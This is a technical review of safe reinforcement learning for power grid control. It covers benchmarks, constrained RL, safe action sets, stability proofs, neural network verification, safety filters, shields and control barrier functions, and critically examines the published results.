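Benchmarks make controllers easier to compare because everyone uses the same simulated grid. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a voltage task in which 12 devices share a 141-bus feeder. The devices are four batteries, four solar inverters, and four loads that can be reduced or postponed. Each has its own controller, which receives the voltage at its bus and at four neighbouring buses, plus the lowest, highest and average voltage on the whole feeder. A day has 48 half-hour steps, and the usual voltage band is 0.94 to 1.06 p.u.

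| Controller | Power losses (MW) | Steps with a violation, usual band | Steps with a violation, 0.96 to 1.04 p.u. |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with a penalty for violations | 0.197 | 0% | 10.2% |
| Constrained RL | 0.205 | 0.01% | 16.5% |
| Droop control | 0.203 | 0% | 12.4% |
| No control | 0.205 | 0% | 18.2% |

The usual band is too wide to test safety, since the feeder had no violations even without control. With the narrower band, the best learned controllers reduced violations by 44% compared with no control, and droop control reduced them by 32%. Pan and colleagues applied the narrower band to the same behaviour without retraining the controllers, so a controller trained for it might do better.

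The task also leaves out overvoltage, since no bus exceeded 1.00 p.u. even when Pan and colleagues doubled the solar capacity. The controllers also receive the lowest voltage on the feeder, which effectively shows them whether a violation exists but not where. Few real feeders could supply this value, because finding it requires a meter at every bus or an estimate. The task has no full-information version, so the results don't show how many violations are due to missing measurements.

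Another task in the benchmark suggests that seeing the whole grid is not enough to prevent overloads. In this task, one controller sees an entire 118-bus transmission grid and decides which generators run. A policy trained only to cut costs overloaded lines in 36% of the time steps. Constrained RL reduced this to 6%, but leaving every generator on reduced it to 3%, at a higher cost.

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) also gives controllers the state of the grid, so it does not test missing sensors. In the harder tasks, though, lines fail without warning. The researchers developed the benchmark with transmission operators, using synthetic data. A controller has to keep the grid running for a month in five-minute steps, mostly by changing how lines connect, and its score is the share of the month that the grid stays running.

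On a 14-bus grid, PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, kept the grid running for 74% of the month. Adding a rule that made it do nothing while every line was below 95% of capacity raised this to 99%. On larger grids with random line failures, the best combinations of learning and rules kept the grid running for only 28 or 29% of the month. Marchesini and colleagues limited each training run to 48 hours of computing, so longer training might improve these scores.

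The researchers also tested constrained RL on the 14-bus grid. It controlled the grid poorly, often exceeded its limits, and caused more severe overloads than the unconstrained algorithms did. They suspect that the constraints made it too hard for the controller to learn the basic task.

### From simulation to a physical grid

None of these studies ran a controller on a physical grid. The word "real" in a title or abstract can refer to the network's layout or to the intended use. For example, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) reports tests on 10,000 randomly generated scenarios for a 200-bus system.

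Hoppe and colleagues name field data and hardware-in-the-loop tests as possible next steps. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the actual control device to a simulated grid, which can reveal slow communication or software faults without endangering customers. A field trial would also show whether devices respond to the controller's commands. For example, a car may have left before the controller reduces its charging.

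If only 10% of the buses in a field trial have meters, the operator can't count the violations at the other 90%, so a controller that merely moves violations to unmetered buses would appear to work. A convincing trial would need temporary meters at some of those buses, with readings that the controller doesn't receive.

### Which figures to ask for

The first thing to check in such a study is how many cases had violations before and after control, counting every bus. A percentage reduction in the total size of violations can hide many small ones, as in the Aachen study. The study should also compare the learned controller with a conventional one, such as droop control, and not just with the uncontrolled grid.

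The study should also report the worst violation, since the mean can be low even when a voltage is high enough to disconnect solar inverters. Hoppe and colleagues plot the lowest voltage in each case, which is more informative than the mean in their results table.

Duration matters most for lines and transformers, which tolerate only brief overloads. Sixty quarter-hours with violations could be spread over two months or form one 15-hour stretch. Survival scores don't show how long overloads last either, because a grid can survive with overloaded lines. The scores also depend on the length of the test. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, which reported near-complete survival, stops each run after 200 steps. That is less than 17 hours at the five-minute interval that *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025)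 gives for this kind of simulation, compared with a month in *RL2Grid*.

If a detector decides when the controller acts, the study should report the share of real violations that the detector missed, including when the network model is wrong. Overall accuracy is not enough, because if one case in a hundred is a violation, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

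## Can the learned policy itself be built to respect limits?

None of the learned controllers in those simulations was guaranteed to respect limits. A developer can get a guarantee by penalizing violations during training, restricting the policy's outputs to safe actions, fixing the shape of its response to voltage, or checking the trained neural network mathematically. These guarantees differ in strength and in how much information about the grid they require.

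### A price on violations

The battery in the earlier example paid a fixed penalty of $20 for each quarter-hour over the limit, which was too little when power cost $300 per megawatt-hour. Constrained RL adjusts the penalty during training. It looks for the policy parameters θ that minimise the expected cost C(θ) while keeping the expected number of violations V(θ) within a budget ε. The usual method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

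L(θ, λ) = C(θ) + λ(V(θ) − ε)

The multiplier λ is the price of one violation. Training alternates between two steps. It first adjusts θ to lower L at the current price, and then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(V(θ) − ε))

Here α is a step size. The price rises while violations exceed the budget and falls when they are below it.

Suppose the battery could profit from breaking the limit in 16 quarter-hours each day, 12 at $80 per megawatt-hour and 4 at $300. At the lower price, full discharge earns $8 more than staying just inside the limit, and at the higher price it earns $30 more. The budget is one violation a day, and α is $1. To keep the example simple, the policy always finds the most profitable response to the current λ and stays within the limit in a tie.

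With λ at zero, the policy breaks the limit 16 times a day. The first update raises λ to $15, which makes 12 of those violations unprofitable. The other 4 continue until λ reaches $30, five updates later. λ then drops to $29, the 4 violations return, and λ jumps to $32. It falls by $1 per update until it reaches $29 again, and the cycle repeats. The average over each cycle is one violation a day, which meets the budget, but the policy at any given update has either four or none. If training stops when λ is $29, the utility gets a policy that breaks the limit four times a day.

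Real algorithms change the policy gradually, which dampens these swings. But the guarantee still covers only the average V(θ), not every moment, and it assumes that training has converged. Violations during training are part of the method, because λ rises only after they occur. Su and colleagues note that some safe RL methods struggle to enforce constraints early in training and need a simulator for that stage. The few cases they found of training on real equipment are mostly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

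In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out another weakness. As violations become rare, the policy gets little feedback about safety, and an expected cost doesn't show whether the current state is likely to lead to a violation. Their alternative scores each state between 0 and 1, where 0 means the current policy will never break a limit from there. Training changes the policy only in directions that improve both the reward and this score. They prove that both improve if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. Their tests cover emergency braking and four other control tasks, none of them an energy system, and the theory assumes the policy receives the full state.

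### A thousand devices on one feeder

*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) used multipliers to train 1,000 devices (334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators) on a standard 123-bus test feeder. Each device has its own neural network with 16 hidden neurons and eight inputs, including electricity prices, the outdoor temperature, the device's state and the local voltage. After training, the devices don't communicate with each other.

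During training, however, the software uses a full model of the feeder. For given power injections s, it finds the voltages v by solving an equation of the form v = Φ(v, s). Differentiating both sides gives

(I − ∂Φ/∂v) ∂v/∂s = ∂Φ/∂s

where I is the identity matrix. This equation determines how a change in any device's power affects the voltages, which ordinary RL would have to infer from trial and error. Solving it is slow, so Zhou and colleagues reuse each result for 80 updates of the neural networks, with a penalty for moving far from the actions at which they calculated it. Training took 15 minutes on a single workstation graphics processor. A version without this reuse took three to five times as long to reach the same cost.

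A separate multiplier for every limit would make training unstable at this scale, so there are only six. The one for voltage applies to the largest violation anywhere on the feeder at each time step, added up over the day. Its budget is zero, so the multiplier can only rise. On one test day, with an upper limit of 1.05 p.u., training with and without the voltage penalty gave these results:

| | Without voltage penalty | With voltage penalty |
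|---|---|---|
| Highest voltage, first phase (p.u.) | 1.0810 | 1.0581 |
| Highest voltage, second phase (p.u.) | 1.0489 | 1.0550 |
| Highest voltage, third phase (p.u.) | 1.0862 | 1.0595 |
| Operating cost | $4,452 | $4,724 |

The penalty reduced the largest violation from 0.0362 to 0.0095 p.u. and raised costs by 6%. But the voltage exceeded the limit on all three phases, including the second, which had been within the limit without the penalty. This may be because the penalty counts only the largest violation at each moment, so it does not discourage smaller ones elsewhere.

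Over 31 test days in January, the trained devices cost about 12% less to run than a simple baseline. That baseline is weak because its batteries stay idle and its generators always run at full power. The trained devices' voltage violations over the month were among the lowest of the methods Zhou and colleagues compared, but the paper shows them only in a chart.

The method therefore needs a great deal of information during training but very little in operation. Zhou and colleagues assume that the trainer has the network model, and errors in that model would affect training much as the wrong line data did in the Aachen study. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the web page of the project behind this work, says a lack of safety guarantees is preventing industry from adopting multi-agent RL.

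### Outputs restricted to safe actions

Designing the policy so that it cannot output an unsafe action gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose a battery helps control a grid's frequency, which must stay within 0.2 Hz of its nominal value. In each step, the battery can shift the frequency by up to 0.1 Hz in either direction, and changes in demand can shift it by up to 0.05 Hz. If the frequency is 0.2 Hz too high, the battery must lower it by at least 0.05 Hz, in case demand pushes it up. If it is 0.1 Hz too high, the battery can safely do anything from lowering it by 0.1 Hz to raising it by 0.05 Hz.

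From every point between −0.2 and +0.2 Hz, the battery has an action that keeps the next value in this range, however demand changes. That makes the range a *robust control-invariant set*. Such a set doesn't always exist. If the battery could shift the frequency by only 0.04 Hz, a long run of disturbances in the same direction would eventually push the frequency over the limit from any starting point. In a real grid the generators also have momentum, so the frequency may still be within the limits when no action can keep it there. The invariant set is therefore smaller than the range within the limits.

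Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, built a policy on this idea. They describe the grid with a linear model,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Ed(t)

where x is the state, u the action and d a disturbance from a bounded set D. Given an invariant set S within the operating limits, the safe actions in state x are

Ω(x) = {u ∈ U : Ax + Bu + Ed ∈ S for every d ∈ D}

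where U contains the actions that the equipment can carry out. If the controller starts in S and always chooses from Ω(x), the next state is in S too, and so is every state after that.

The remaining problem is to make a neural network choose from Ω(x), which changes with the state. It is easy to limit each of the network's outputs to between −1 and 1. Tabas and Zhang then stretch this box to fit the set of safe actions:

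u = Kx + v · ‖v‖∞ / γ(v)

Kx is the action of a simple linear controller known to be safe, v is the neural network's output, and ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value in v. The function γ(v) gives the factor by which the set of safe actions, measured from Kx, would have to be scaled for v to lie on its edge. An output of zero therefore gives the linear controller's action, and an output on the edge of the box gives an action on the edge of the safe set.

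In the battery example, if K = −0.4 and the frequency is 0.1 Hz too high, the linear controller lowers it by 0.04 Hz. An output of 1 raises it by 0.05 Hz, an output of 0.5 raises it by 0.005 Hz, and an output of −1 lowers it by 0.1 Hz. All four changes are safe.

The safe set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, so calculating γ(v) only requires taking the largest of a list of numbers, whereas other methods solve an optimisation problem for every action. The formula is also differentiable, so training can take it into account. Most importantly, the guarantee holds at every step, for every disturbance in D and for any neural network weights, including the random ones at the start of training.

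Tabas and Zhang tested the policy in 2021 on a simulated 9-bus grid with three generators, three controllable resources such as batteries, and three uncontrolled loads. They trained it for 200 episodes of 100 steps, each step lasting 0.05 seconds, with a limit of 0.1 radians on the generators' rotor angles. The policy stayed within the limit throughout training. An ordinary policy trained with a penalty for violations exceeded the limit early in training, learned to comply, and then exceeded it again in a test with new disturbances.

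The safe policy also cost less to run than the linear controller in the test runs. But the linear controller was designed to make S as large as possible, not to minimize cost, so it was easy to beat on cost. The simulation appears to use the same linear equations as the proof. If so, it doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong. In principle, D can include model errors, but a larger D makes the invariant set smaller and may leave none at all.

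This method needs the most information while it is running. On the 9-bus grid, x contains the angle and frequency of every generator. If the battery's frequency is 0.2 Hz too high but is estimated to be 0.1 Hz too high, the formula permits an action that raises it by 0.05 Hz. Demand may add another 0.05 Hz, for a total deviation of 0.3 Hz. To remain safe with uncertain measurements, the policy would have to choose an action that belongs to Ω(x) for every state x consistent with those measurements, and on the two-street feeder there was no such action.

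Tabas and Zhang left decentralised control and changes in the network's layout to future work. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) covers methods from the broader field that prove stability or keep the state in a safe set. Combinations of the two have been the most active area since 2022. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that large systems and partial observability remain the main obstacles to scaling these methods.

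### Stability from local readings

Voltage control offers a guarantee that needs much less information. Suppose each inverter measures only the deviation eᵢ of its own voltage from the target and adjusts its reactive power qᵢ by

qᵢ(t+1) = qᵢ(t) − fᵢ(eᵢ(t))

where fᵢ can be a neural network. In the linear approximation for a feeder without loops, the deviations then follow

e(t+1) = e(t) − X f(e(t))

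The entries of the matrix X measure how much reactive power at one bus changes the voltage at another. X is symmetric, and it is positive definite because every line has positive reactance.

The voltages settle at their targets if each fᵢ is continuous, is zero at zero, and satisfies

0 < fᵢ(eᵢ)/eᵢ < 2/λmax(X)

for every non-zero deviation. The middle term is the slope of the line from the origin to the response curve, and λmax(X) is the largest eigenvalue of X. An inverter must therefore always push against the deviation, but not too hard. A simple way to meet the lower bound is to make the response monotone, so that a higher voltage always produces a stronger correction.

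The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks at every step. Take W = eᵀX⁻¹e. After one step,

W(t+1) = W(t) − 2eᵀf + fᵀXf

If sᵢ denotes the slope fᵢ(eᵢ)/eᵢ, the last term is at most λmax(X) Σᵢ sᵢ²eᵢ². Since each sᵢ is below 2/λmax(X), this bound is less than 2 Σᵢ sᵢeᵢ², which equals 2eᵀf. So W falls at every step until the deviation is zero.

With a single inverter and X = 0.05 p.u. per megavar, the slope must be below 40 megavars per p.u. The limit for the droop rule discussed earlier was half as high because that rule calculates its output from scratch at each step instead of adjusting the previous one. Within the bound, the response can have almost any shape, such as gentle near the target and steep further away, and training can search for the best one. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) builds a slope limit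 into the neural networks, trains each one on local data, and reports better performance than linear controllers or unconstrained neural networks.

No inverter needs information about the rest of the network. The designer needs only an upper bound on λmax(X) rather than an exact model, but the bound must be correct. In *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025), slopes designed close to the stability boundary worked in a detailed simulation, but raising them by 10% made the voltage oscillate until it exceeded the grid's physical limits. In the linear model, stability depends on the slopes multiplied by X, so a network 10% more sensitive than the designer assumed would have the same effect. Slopes designed under stricter stability conditions left more room for error but regulated voltage less well.

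Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, extend the idea to inverters that can exchange some readings. Each inverter calculates a desired output φᵢ from the voltages it receives and moves a fraction ε of the way towards it:

q(t+1) = q(t) + ε(φ(v(t)) − q(t))

The desired outputs must satisfy

Σᵢ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′))(vᵢ − vᵢ′) ≤ 0

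for any two sets of voltages v and v′. An inverter without communication meets its part of this condition if its desired output never rises with its own voltage. Inverters that communicate only have to meet it as a group, which gives training more freedom. The step ε has to be below both 1 and 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²), where L is the steepest response and ‖X‖ measures the size of X. If L‖X‖ is 3, for example, ε must be below 0.2, so steep responses require slow adjustments. The rule also keeps each inverter within its capacity, because q always moves between two permitted values.

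Even the tuning may need no central model. Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, consider linear responses fᵢ = kᵢeᵢ. They want to choose the gains kᵢ to minimise voltage deviations across the whole network, plus a penalty on large gains. Normally this requires measurements from everywhere. They prove that in the linear model each inverter can calculate its own part of the gradient from its own voltage readings. Looking one step ahead, the gradient is

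∂J/∂kᵢ = −2eᵢ(0)eᵢ(1) + μᵢkᵢ

where J is the quantity to minimise and μᵢ sets the penalty on a large gain. If the deviation has the same sign after the correction, the correction was too small, and the first term pushes the gain up. If the sign has flipped, the correction overshot, and the gain falls. For T steps ahead, a similar sum over 2T readings replaces the product.

This works because X is symmetric. A change in reactive power at one bus affects the voltage at a second bus exactly as much as the same change at the second would affect the voltage at the first, so an inverter can work out its effect on the rest of the network from its own voltage readings. The calculation is exact only if real power stays constant while the inverter collects those readings, so a passing cloud would distort it. Someone also has to choose in advance a range of gains that leaves a margin of stability, which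 still takes some knowledge of the network.

However, stability does not keep the voltage within its limits at every moment. If a single inverter's slope times X is 1.8, each step multiplies the deviation by −0.8. A voltage that starts at 1.07 p.u. then drops to 0.944 p.u. before it settles, breaking the upper limit and then the lower one. The voltage may also settle outside its limits. Suppose solar power raises it to 1.07 p.u. and the inverter can absorb at most 0.3 megavars, which lowers the voltage by 0.015 p.u. The system is stable at 1.055 p.u., but that is still over the limit.

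Local control also cannot correct a voltage that no inverter measures. On the two-street feeder, an inverter at the near bus would measure 1.00 p.u. and do nothing while the far bus stayed at 1.06 p.u. The proofs assume that real power changes slowly compared with the controllers, and they use the linear approximation. Yuan and colleagues note that for the full power flow equations, their result implies stability only near the point where the voltages settle, and they do not specify how near.

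### Bounding the worst case

A trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so software can try to prove a bound on its outputs for a whole range of inputs. For an upper voltage limit, it looks for the worst violation

ν = max over x in 𝒳 of max(0, V(x) − Vᵐᵃˣ)

where V(x) is the voltage that the network's answer implies for input x and 𝒳 is the range of inputs.

Consider a tiny network whose input is a load d between 0.6 and 1.0 MW. It has two neurons, h₁ = max(0, d − 0.8) and h₂ = max(0, 0.8 − d), and its output is V = 1.03 + 0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂. Each neuron can reach 0.2, so a crude bound is V ≤ 1.07 p.u. But they can't both reach 0.2 for the same load. A better method draws a straight line above each neuron's curve:

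h₁ ≤ 0.5(d − 0.6) and h₂ ≤ 0.5(1.0 − d)

Adding the two gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2. This proves, without testing any loads, that V ≤ 1.05 p.u. for every load in the range.

In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the curves add up and loosen the bound. The software can divide the problem into cases, such as "this neuron is zero" and "this neuron is positive", and bound each case separately. To find the worst violation, it picks a threshold and tries to prove that the violation never exceeds it. It lowers the threshold if the proof succeeds and raises it if it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The final number is always a valid upper bound, but it may be far above the true worst case.

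Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified neural networks that approximate optimal power flow for grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, with loads between 60 and 100% of nominal. They also added a worst-case bound to the training objective, which makes the training penalise violations over the whole input range instead of just at the training examples. For the neural networks that predict the voltage at every bus, the average voltage violation on 5,000 test cases rounded to zero on all four grids. The worst cases were quite different:

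| Grid | Worst test case (p.u. beyond limit) | Verified bound (p.u. beyond limit) | Verified bound with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.13 | 3.44 |
| 118 buses | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| 300 buses | 0.08 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 | 0.35 | 53.0 |

A bound of 53 times nominal voltage reflects the looseness of the proof more than the behavior of the grid. The new training made the bounds much tighter, but it increased training time by 42% on the largest grid. Even 0.35 p.u. beyond the limit is still far more than solar inverters tolerate. The true worst case for the 793-bus grid is between 0.05 and 0.35 p.u. beyond the limit. The software had at most five minutes for each search, so more computing might narrow that range. The clearest success was on the 57-bus grid, where Giraud and colleagues proved that the predicted line flows never exceed their limits.

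They also verified neural networks that predict only the generators' settings. For these networks, the bounds on generator voltage were tighter, from zero to 0.10 p.u. beyond the limit. However, a conventional solver has to calculate the remaining voltages and the line flows, and the verification software can't handle that calculation. On the 300-bus grid, the worst line overload in the test cases rose from 1.20 to 1.77 p.u. with the new training, which penalised only violations at the generators.

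When a neural network predicts all the voltages, they may not satisfy the power flow equations for the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the voltages from the new training matched individual loads to only 85% for real power and 72% for reactive power. The bound therefore applies to the predicted voltages, which may differ from those on the physical grid. Line current calculations are also sensitive to voltage errors. In an example from Giraud and colleagues, a voltage error of 0.01 p.u. on a line with very low reactance becomes a current error of about 50 p.u.

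An incorrect network model causes a similar problem. The verification software uses the model's line data to calculate currents and power, so its proof applies to the modeled grid rather than the real one. If a load measurement is missing and an estimate replaces it, the bound still covers the neural network's output for that estimate. The bound remains valid for generator settings, which depend only on that output, but not for voltages and line flows, which also depend on the true load. If households with solar panels begin to export power, their net load becomes negative and falls outside the verified range.

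In principle, the software could also search over all possible values of each unmeasured load. The bound would then cover the missing information, but it would be higher. On the two-street feeder, where the far voltage may be either 1.06 or 0.94 p.u., the bound would be at least 0.01 p.u. beyond the limits for any neural network, however well trained.

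## Can a separate safety filter work when it too has incomplete information?

Retraining a neural network invalidates any proof about its outputs, and verifying a large network takes a long time. A safety filter avoids both problems by checking each action just before the equipment carries it out, instead of verifying the network. It can be used with any policy, even a network with random weights. But the filter usually depends on the same meters and grid model as the policy, so the same missing or wrong information can lead the policy to choose an unsafe action and the filter to allow it.

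### Propose, check, replace

At each step, the policy proposes an action ã. The filter predicts the result and passes the action on if it can show that the result is safe. Otherwise it sends a substitute s(ã):

a = ã if ã passes the check, and a = s(ã) if it fails

The substitute can be the safe action closest to the proposal, the output of a simpler controller, or a fixed choice such as leaving everything as it is.

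In the noon battery example, the policy tries to sell 0.5 MW when power costs $300 per megawatt-hour. The filter predicts a voltage of 1.07 p.u. and cuts the sale to 0.1 MW, which gives 1.05 p.u. The price doesn't affect this cut, though it did affect what the policy learned from a $20 penalty.

The filter's prediction is only as accurate as its model. Suppose the far street on the two-street feeder exports 0.45 MW while the near street consumes the same amount. With r₂ = 0.1, the filter calculates a far voltage of 1.045 p.u. and accepts the export. If the outer cable has 20% more resistance than the model assumes, the voltage is actually 1.054 p.u. A filter can allow for such an error if someone has stated how large it can be. To cover any r₂ up to 0.12, it must limit the far street's exports to about 0.42 MW.

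The filter also needs a bound on unmeasured quantities. In the worked example of state estimation, the estimated voltage was 1.049 p.u. and the true voltage was 1.055 p.u. A filter that compared this estimate with the limit would have missed the violation, as would the policy, because both received the same wrong estimate. A filter adds an independent check only if it has its own sensors, its own model or a margin for error.

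A third condition is that a safe action now must leave a safe action available later. Suppose the far-end voltage falls to 0.94 p.u. between 18:00 and 20:00 on winter evenings unless the battery discharges at 0.2 MW, which raises it to 0.95. This takes 0.4 MWh, exactly what the battery holds at 17:00, when the policy proposes selling 0.1 MW for an hour. The voltage at 17:00 is fine, so a filter that checks only one step ahead accepts the sale. The battery is then empty at 19:30, the voltage drops to 0.94 p.u., and no action can raise it, so the filter needed to refuse the sale at 17:00.

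### A one-step check on a simulated transmission grid

An experiment from April 2026 shows how far a one-step check can get. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* uses Grid2Op, a simulator of transmission grids. Its filter simulates one step ahead and vetoes an action if any line would exceed its rating. One policy chooses grid actions directly. Another, the hierarchical policy, chooses more abstract goals for how the lines should connect. In 20 episodes on a 14-bus grid, each with a forced line outage, the results were:

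| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading, relative to rating | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct policy, no filter | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Direct policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The loading figures are averages of the highest loading in each episode. The filter tripled the direct policy's survival time, but peak loading still averaged 14% above the rating, so the filter did not enforce the line limits as the hard rule the paper describes. This is probably because an outage can overload a line whatever the controller does. According to the paper's appendix, the filter replaces a vetoed action with doing nothing, which does not relieve an overloaded line. The paper does not prove that this substitute is safe.

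With the hierarchical policy, the filter intervened only five times in 20 episodes, so the success was probably due mostly to the policy. Testing the hierarchical policy without the filter under outages on this grid would have settled this, but the experiment did not include that test.

The comparison also lacks a controller that always does nothing. The appendix lists only two kinds of action, doing nothing and disconnecting a line, although the main text also lists reconnecting lines and changing generator output. If the appendix is right, a poor policy fails by disconnecting too many lines, and any filter that often replaces its choices with doing nothing will look good. In 30 episodes without forced outages, random actions with the filter lasted only 102 steps on average, even though the average peak loading was 0.96. Passing a check on line loading was evidently not enough to keep the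 grid running.

The policies were then tested on a 118-bus grid without retraining. Every variant survived all 200 steps, including the direct policy without a filter, so this test was too easy to show a benefit in survival. Peak loading was 0.88 for the unfiltered direct policy and 0.87 for the full system. The hierarchical policy without the filter came closest to the limit, at 0.98, so the filter made a difference in that case.

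The paper's numbers deserve some caution, partly because the samples are small. Surviving 20 episodes out of 20 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14% per episode. The paper doesn't state the number of episodes on the large grid, but its default is five, and surviving all five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The paper also gives two different veto thresholds, 1.0 and 0.98, describes the substitute action in two different ways, and still contains a drafting note about missing charts.

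The filter had full information, since it received the complete state of the simulated grid and made its predictions with the simulator's own model. The peak loading of 1.14 therefore occurred even though no meters were missing.

### Shields that track every possible state

A shield that tracks the belief support, the set of states that are still possible, deals with both missing information and later consequences. The shield of Carr and colleagues updates this set after every action and observation. It permits an action only if, whatever the controller observes next, some policy can still guarantee safety from the new set.

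For a small example, take the milder version of the two-street feeder, where the far street exports or imports 0.4 MW and its voltage is 1.04 or 0.96 p.u. Each quarter-hour, the controller can leave the transformer at its normal setting, raise the feeder's voltage by 0.03 p.u. or lower it by 0.03 p.u. The shield is then a short table:

| What the far street may be doing | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
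| Exporting | Normal setting, lower |
| Importing | Normal setting, raise |
| Either | Normal setting |

The normal setting is always safe, so the controller always has at least one permitted action. The policy can choose any permitted action. A policy might have learned to lower the voltage on every sunny afternoon because the far street usually exported power then. If the residents later bought electric cars, the shield would prevent harm by blocking that action whenever the street might be importing power.

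In experiments by Carr and colleagues, giving the policy the belief support as an extra input helped, but the policy still took unsafe actions, sometimes even after training. The belief support summarises the past, whereas the shield also works out the consequences of each action. The shield often made learning faster too, because the policy spent no time on actions that end an episode badly.

Carr and colleagues report that policies trained with the shield can stay safe after it is gradually switched off. This may suit tasks where the shield is too cautious and an occasional violation is tolerable, but safety is no longer guaranteed once the shield is off.

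The shield relies on the list of possible transitions described earlier, which may contain extra ones. If the shield must also guarantee that the controller eventually reaches a goal, such as a charged battery, the list has to be exact, because a transition that exists only in the model could look like a route to the goal. The basic guarantee also sets no deadline, so a battery needed at 18:00 may not be charged by then. Shields with a deadline are possible, but the developer has to specify the deadline.

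### Building the shield in parts

A large system has so many belief supports that a single shield for it soon takes too long to compute. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into smaller ones.

Each part consists of some of the states plus every state that the system could enter directly from them. The software treats those border states as end points, since another part is responsible for what happens there. It then computes a separate shield for each part, and it can do this for all of them at the same time. During operation, every part receives the same history of actions and observations and keeps track of which of its own states are still possible. The controller may take an action only if all the parts permit it:

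permitted actions = ν₁(B₁) ∩ ν₂(B₂) ∩ … ∩ νₙ(Bₙ)

Here Bᵢ is the set of possible states within part i, and νᵢ(Bᵢ) is the set of actions that part i's shield permits. The paper proves that no sequence of permitted actions can lead to an unsafe state if the parts together cover every state.

If no possible state is unsafe at one step, and every part permits the action, then no state that could follow within any part is unsafe. Every state that could follow belongs to at least one part, so no possible state is unsafe at the next step.

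The theorem does not show that any permitted action remains. On the original two-street feeder, with 0.6 MW in either direction, a part that covers the exporting case would permit only lowering the voltage, and a part that covers the importing case would permit only raising it. When both cases are possible, the two parts permit no action in common. The shield then permits nothing unsafe, but it leaves the controller with no permitted action even though the controller still has to act.

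The computing times show what the division gains. The tasks are small simulated worlds in which an agent moves across squares with limited or noisy sensors:

| Task | States in whole model | Time for one shield (s) | States per part | Time for shield in parts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid traps | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Cross terrain with limited fuel, smaller map | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
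| Cross terrain with limited fuel, larger map | 4,609 | Over 100,000 | 1,235 | 860 |
| Intercept a robot | 49,235 | Over 100,000 | 10,032 | 4,601 |

Carr and colleagues claim that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones. The model sizes they list don't support this. For each task, the largest listed model that the new method solved has 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest that a single shield solved. One further environment was too large for the software to count its states. Computing time did improve by two orders of magnitude on the larger fuel task, where the single shield had not finished after running more than 100 times as long as the new method.

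Agents with either kind of shield never entered an unsafe state, while unshielded agents did so 3,153 times during training and 1,023 times afterwards. The shields also helped with the task itself. After training, 95% of runs with either kind of shield succeeded, compared with 40% without one. During training, the success rate was 75% with the shield in parts and 90% with the single shield.

None of these tasks is an energy system. If each house on a street can either export or import, a model with 49,235 states can represent 15 houses but not 16. A person also chose the parts, mostly by cutting the map into quarters. A distribution network might divide naturally by feeder, although power flow couples all the buses on one feeder. The paper doesn't yet offer an automatic way to choose the parts, but it suggests looking for groups of states with few transitions between them.

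### Control barrier functions

Shields need a finite list of states and actions, but voltage and power vary continuously. A common filter for continuous quantities is a control barrier function h(x), which is non-negative exactly when the state x is safe. For an upper voltage limit of 1.05, h can be the distance to the limit, h = 1.05 − V.

If the state changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, the filter requires

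∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there. The system may approach the limit quickly when it is far away, but the permitted speed falls to zero at the limit. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's proposal from those that satisfy the condition. A computer can usually do this in milliseconds.

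Suppose the controller directly sets how fast the voltage changes, and α(h) = 0.5h per minute. At a voltage of 1.03 p.u., h is 0.02, so the voltage may rise by at most 0.01 p.u. per minute. If the policy proposes 0.02, the filter reduces it to 0.01. At 1.04 p.u. the maximum is 0.005, and at 1.05 it is zero.

The hard part is finding an h for which the equipment can always satisfy the condition. If a cloud can change the voltage faster than the inverters can correct it, the distance to the limit is not a valid barrier function. Van Wijk and colleagues avoid this problem with the backup controller described earlier, which takes over if the filter finds no suitable action.

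### How much room an estimation error takes

All of this assumes that the filter receives the true state x. In practice it receives an estimate x̂, and the cost of that is easy to derive. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than e, and h has Lipschitz constant L, which means that h changes by at most L times the change in the state. Then

|h(x) − h(x̂)| ≤ L · |x − x̂| ≤ Le

so

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − Le

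A safety filter can work with an estimate x̂ of the true state x if it keeps a margin for the estimation error. Suppose the state is safe when h(x) is at least zero, h has Lipschitz constant L, and the estimate is within e of the true state. Then h(x) is at least h(x̂) − Le, so the true state is safe whenever h(x̂) is at least Le.

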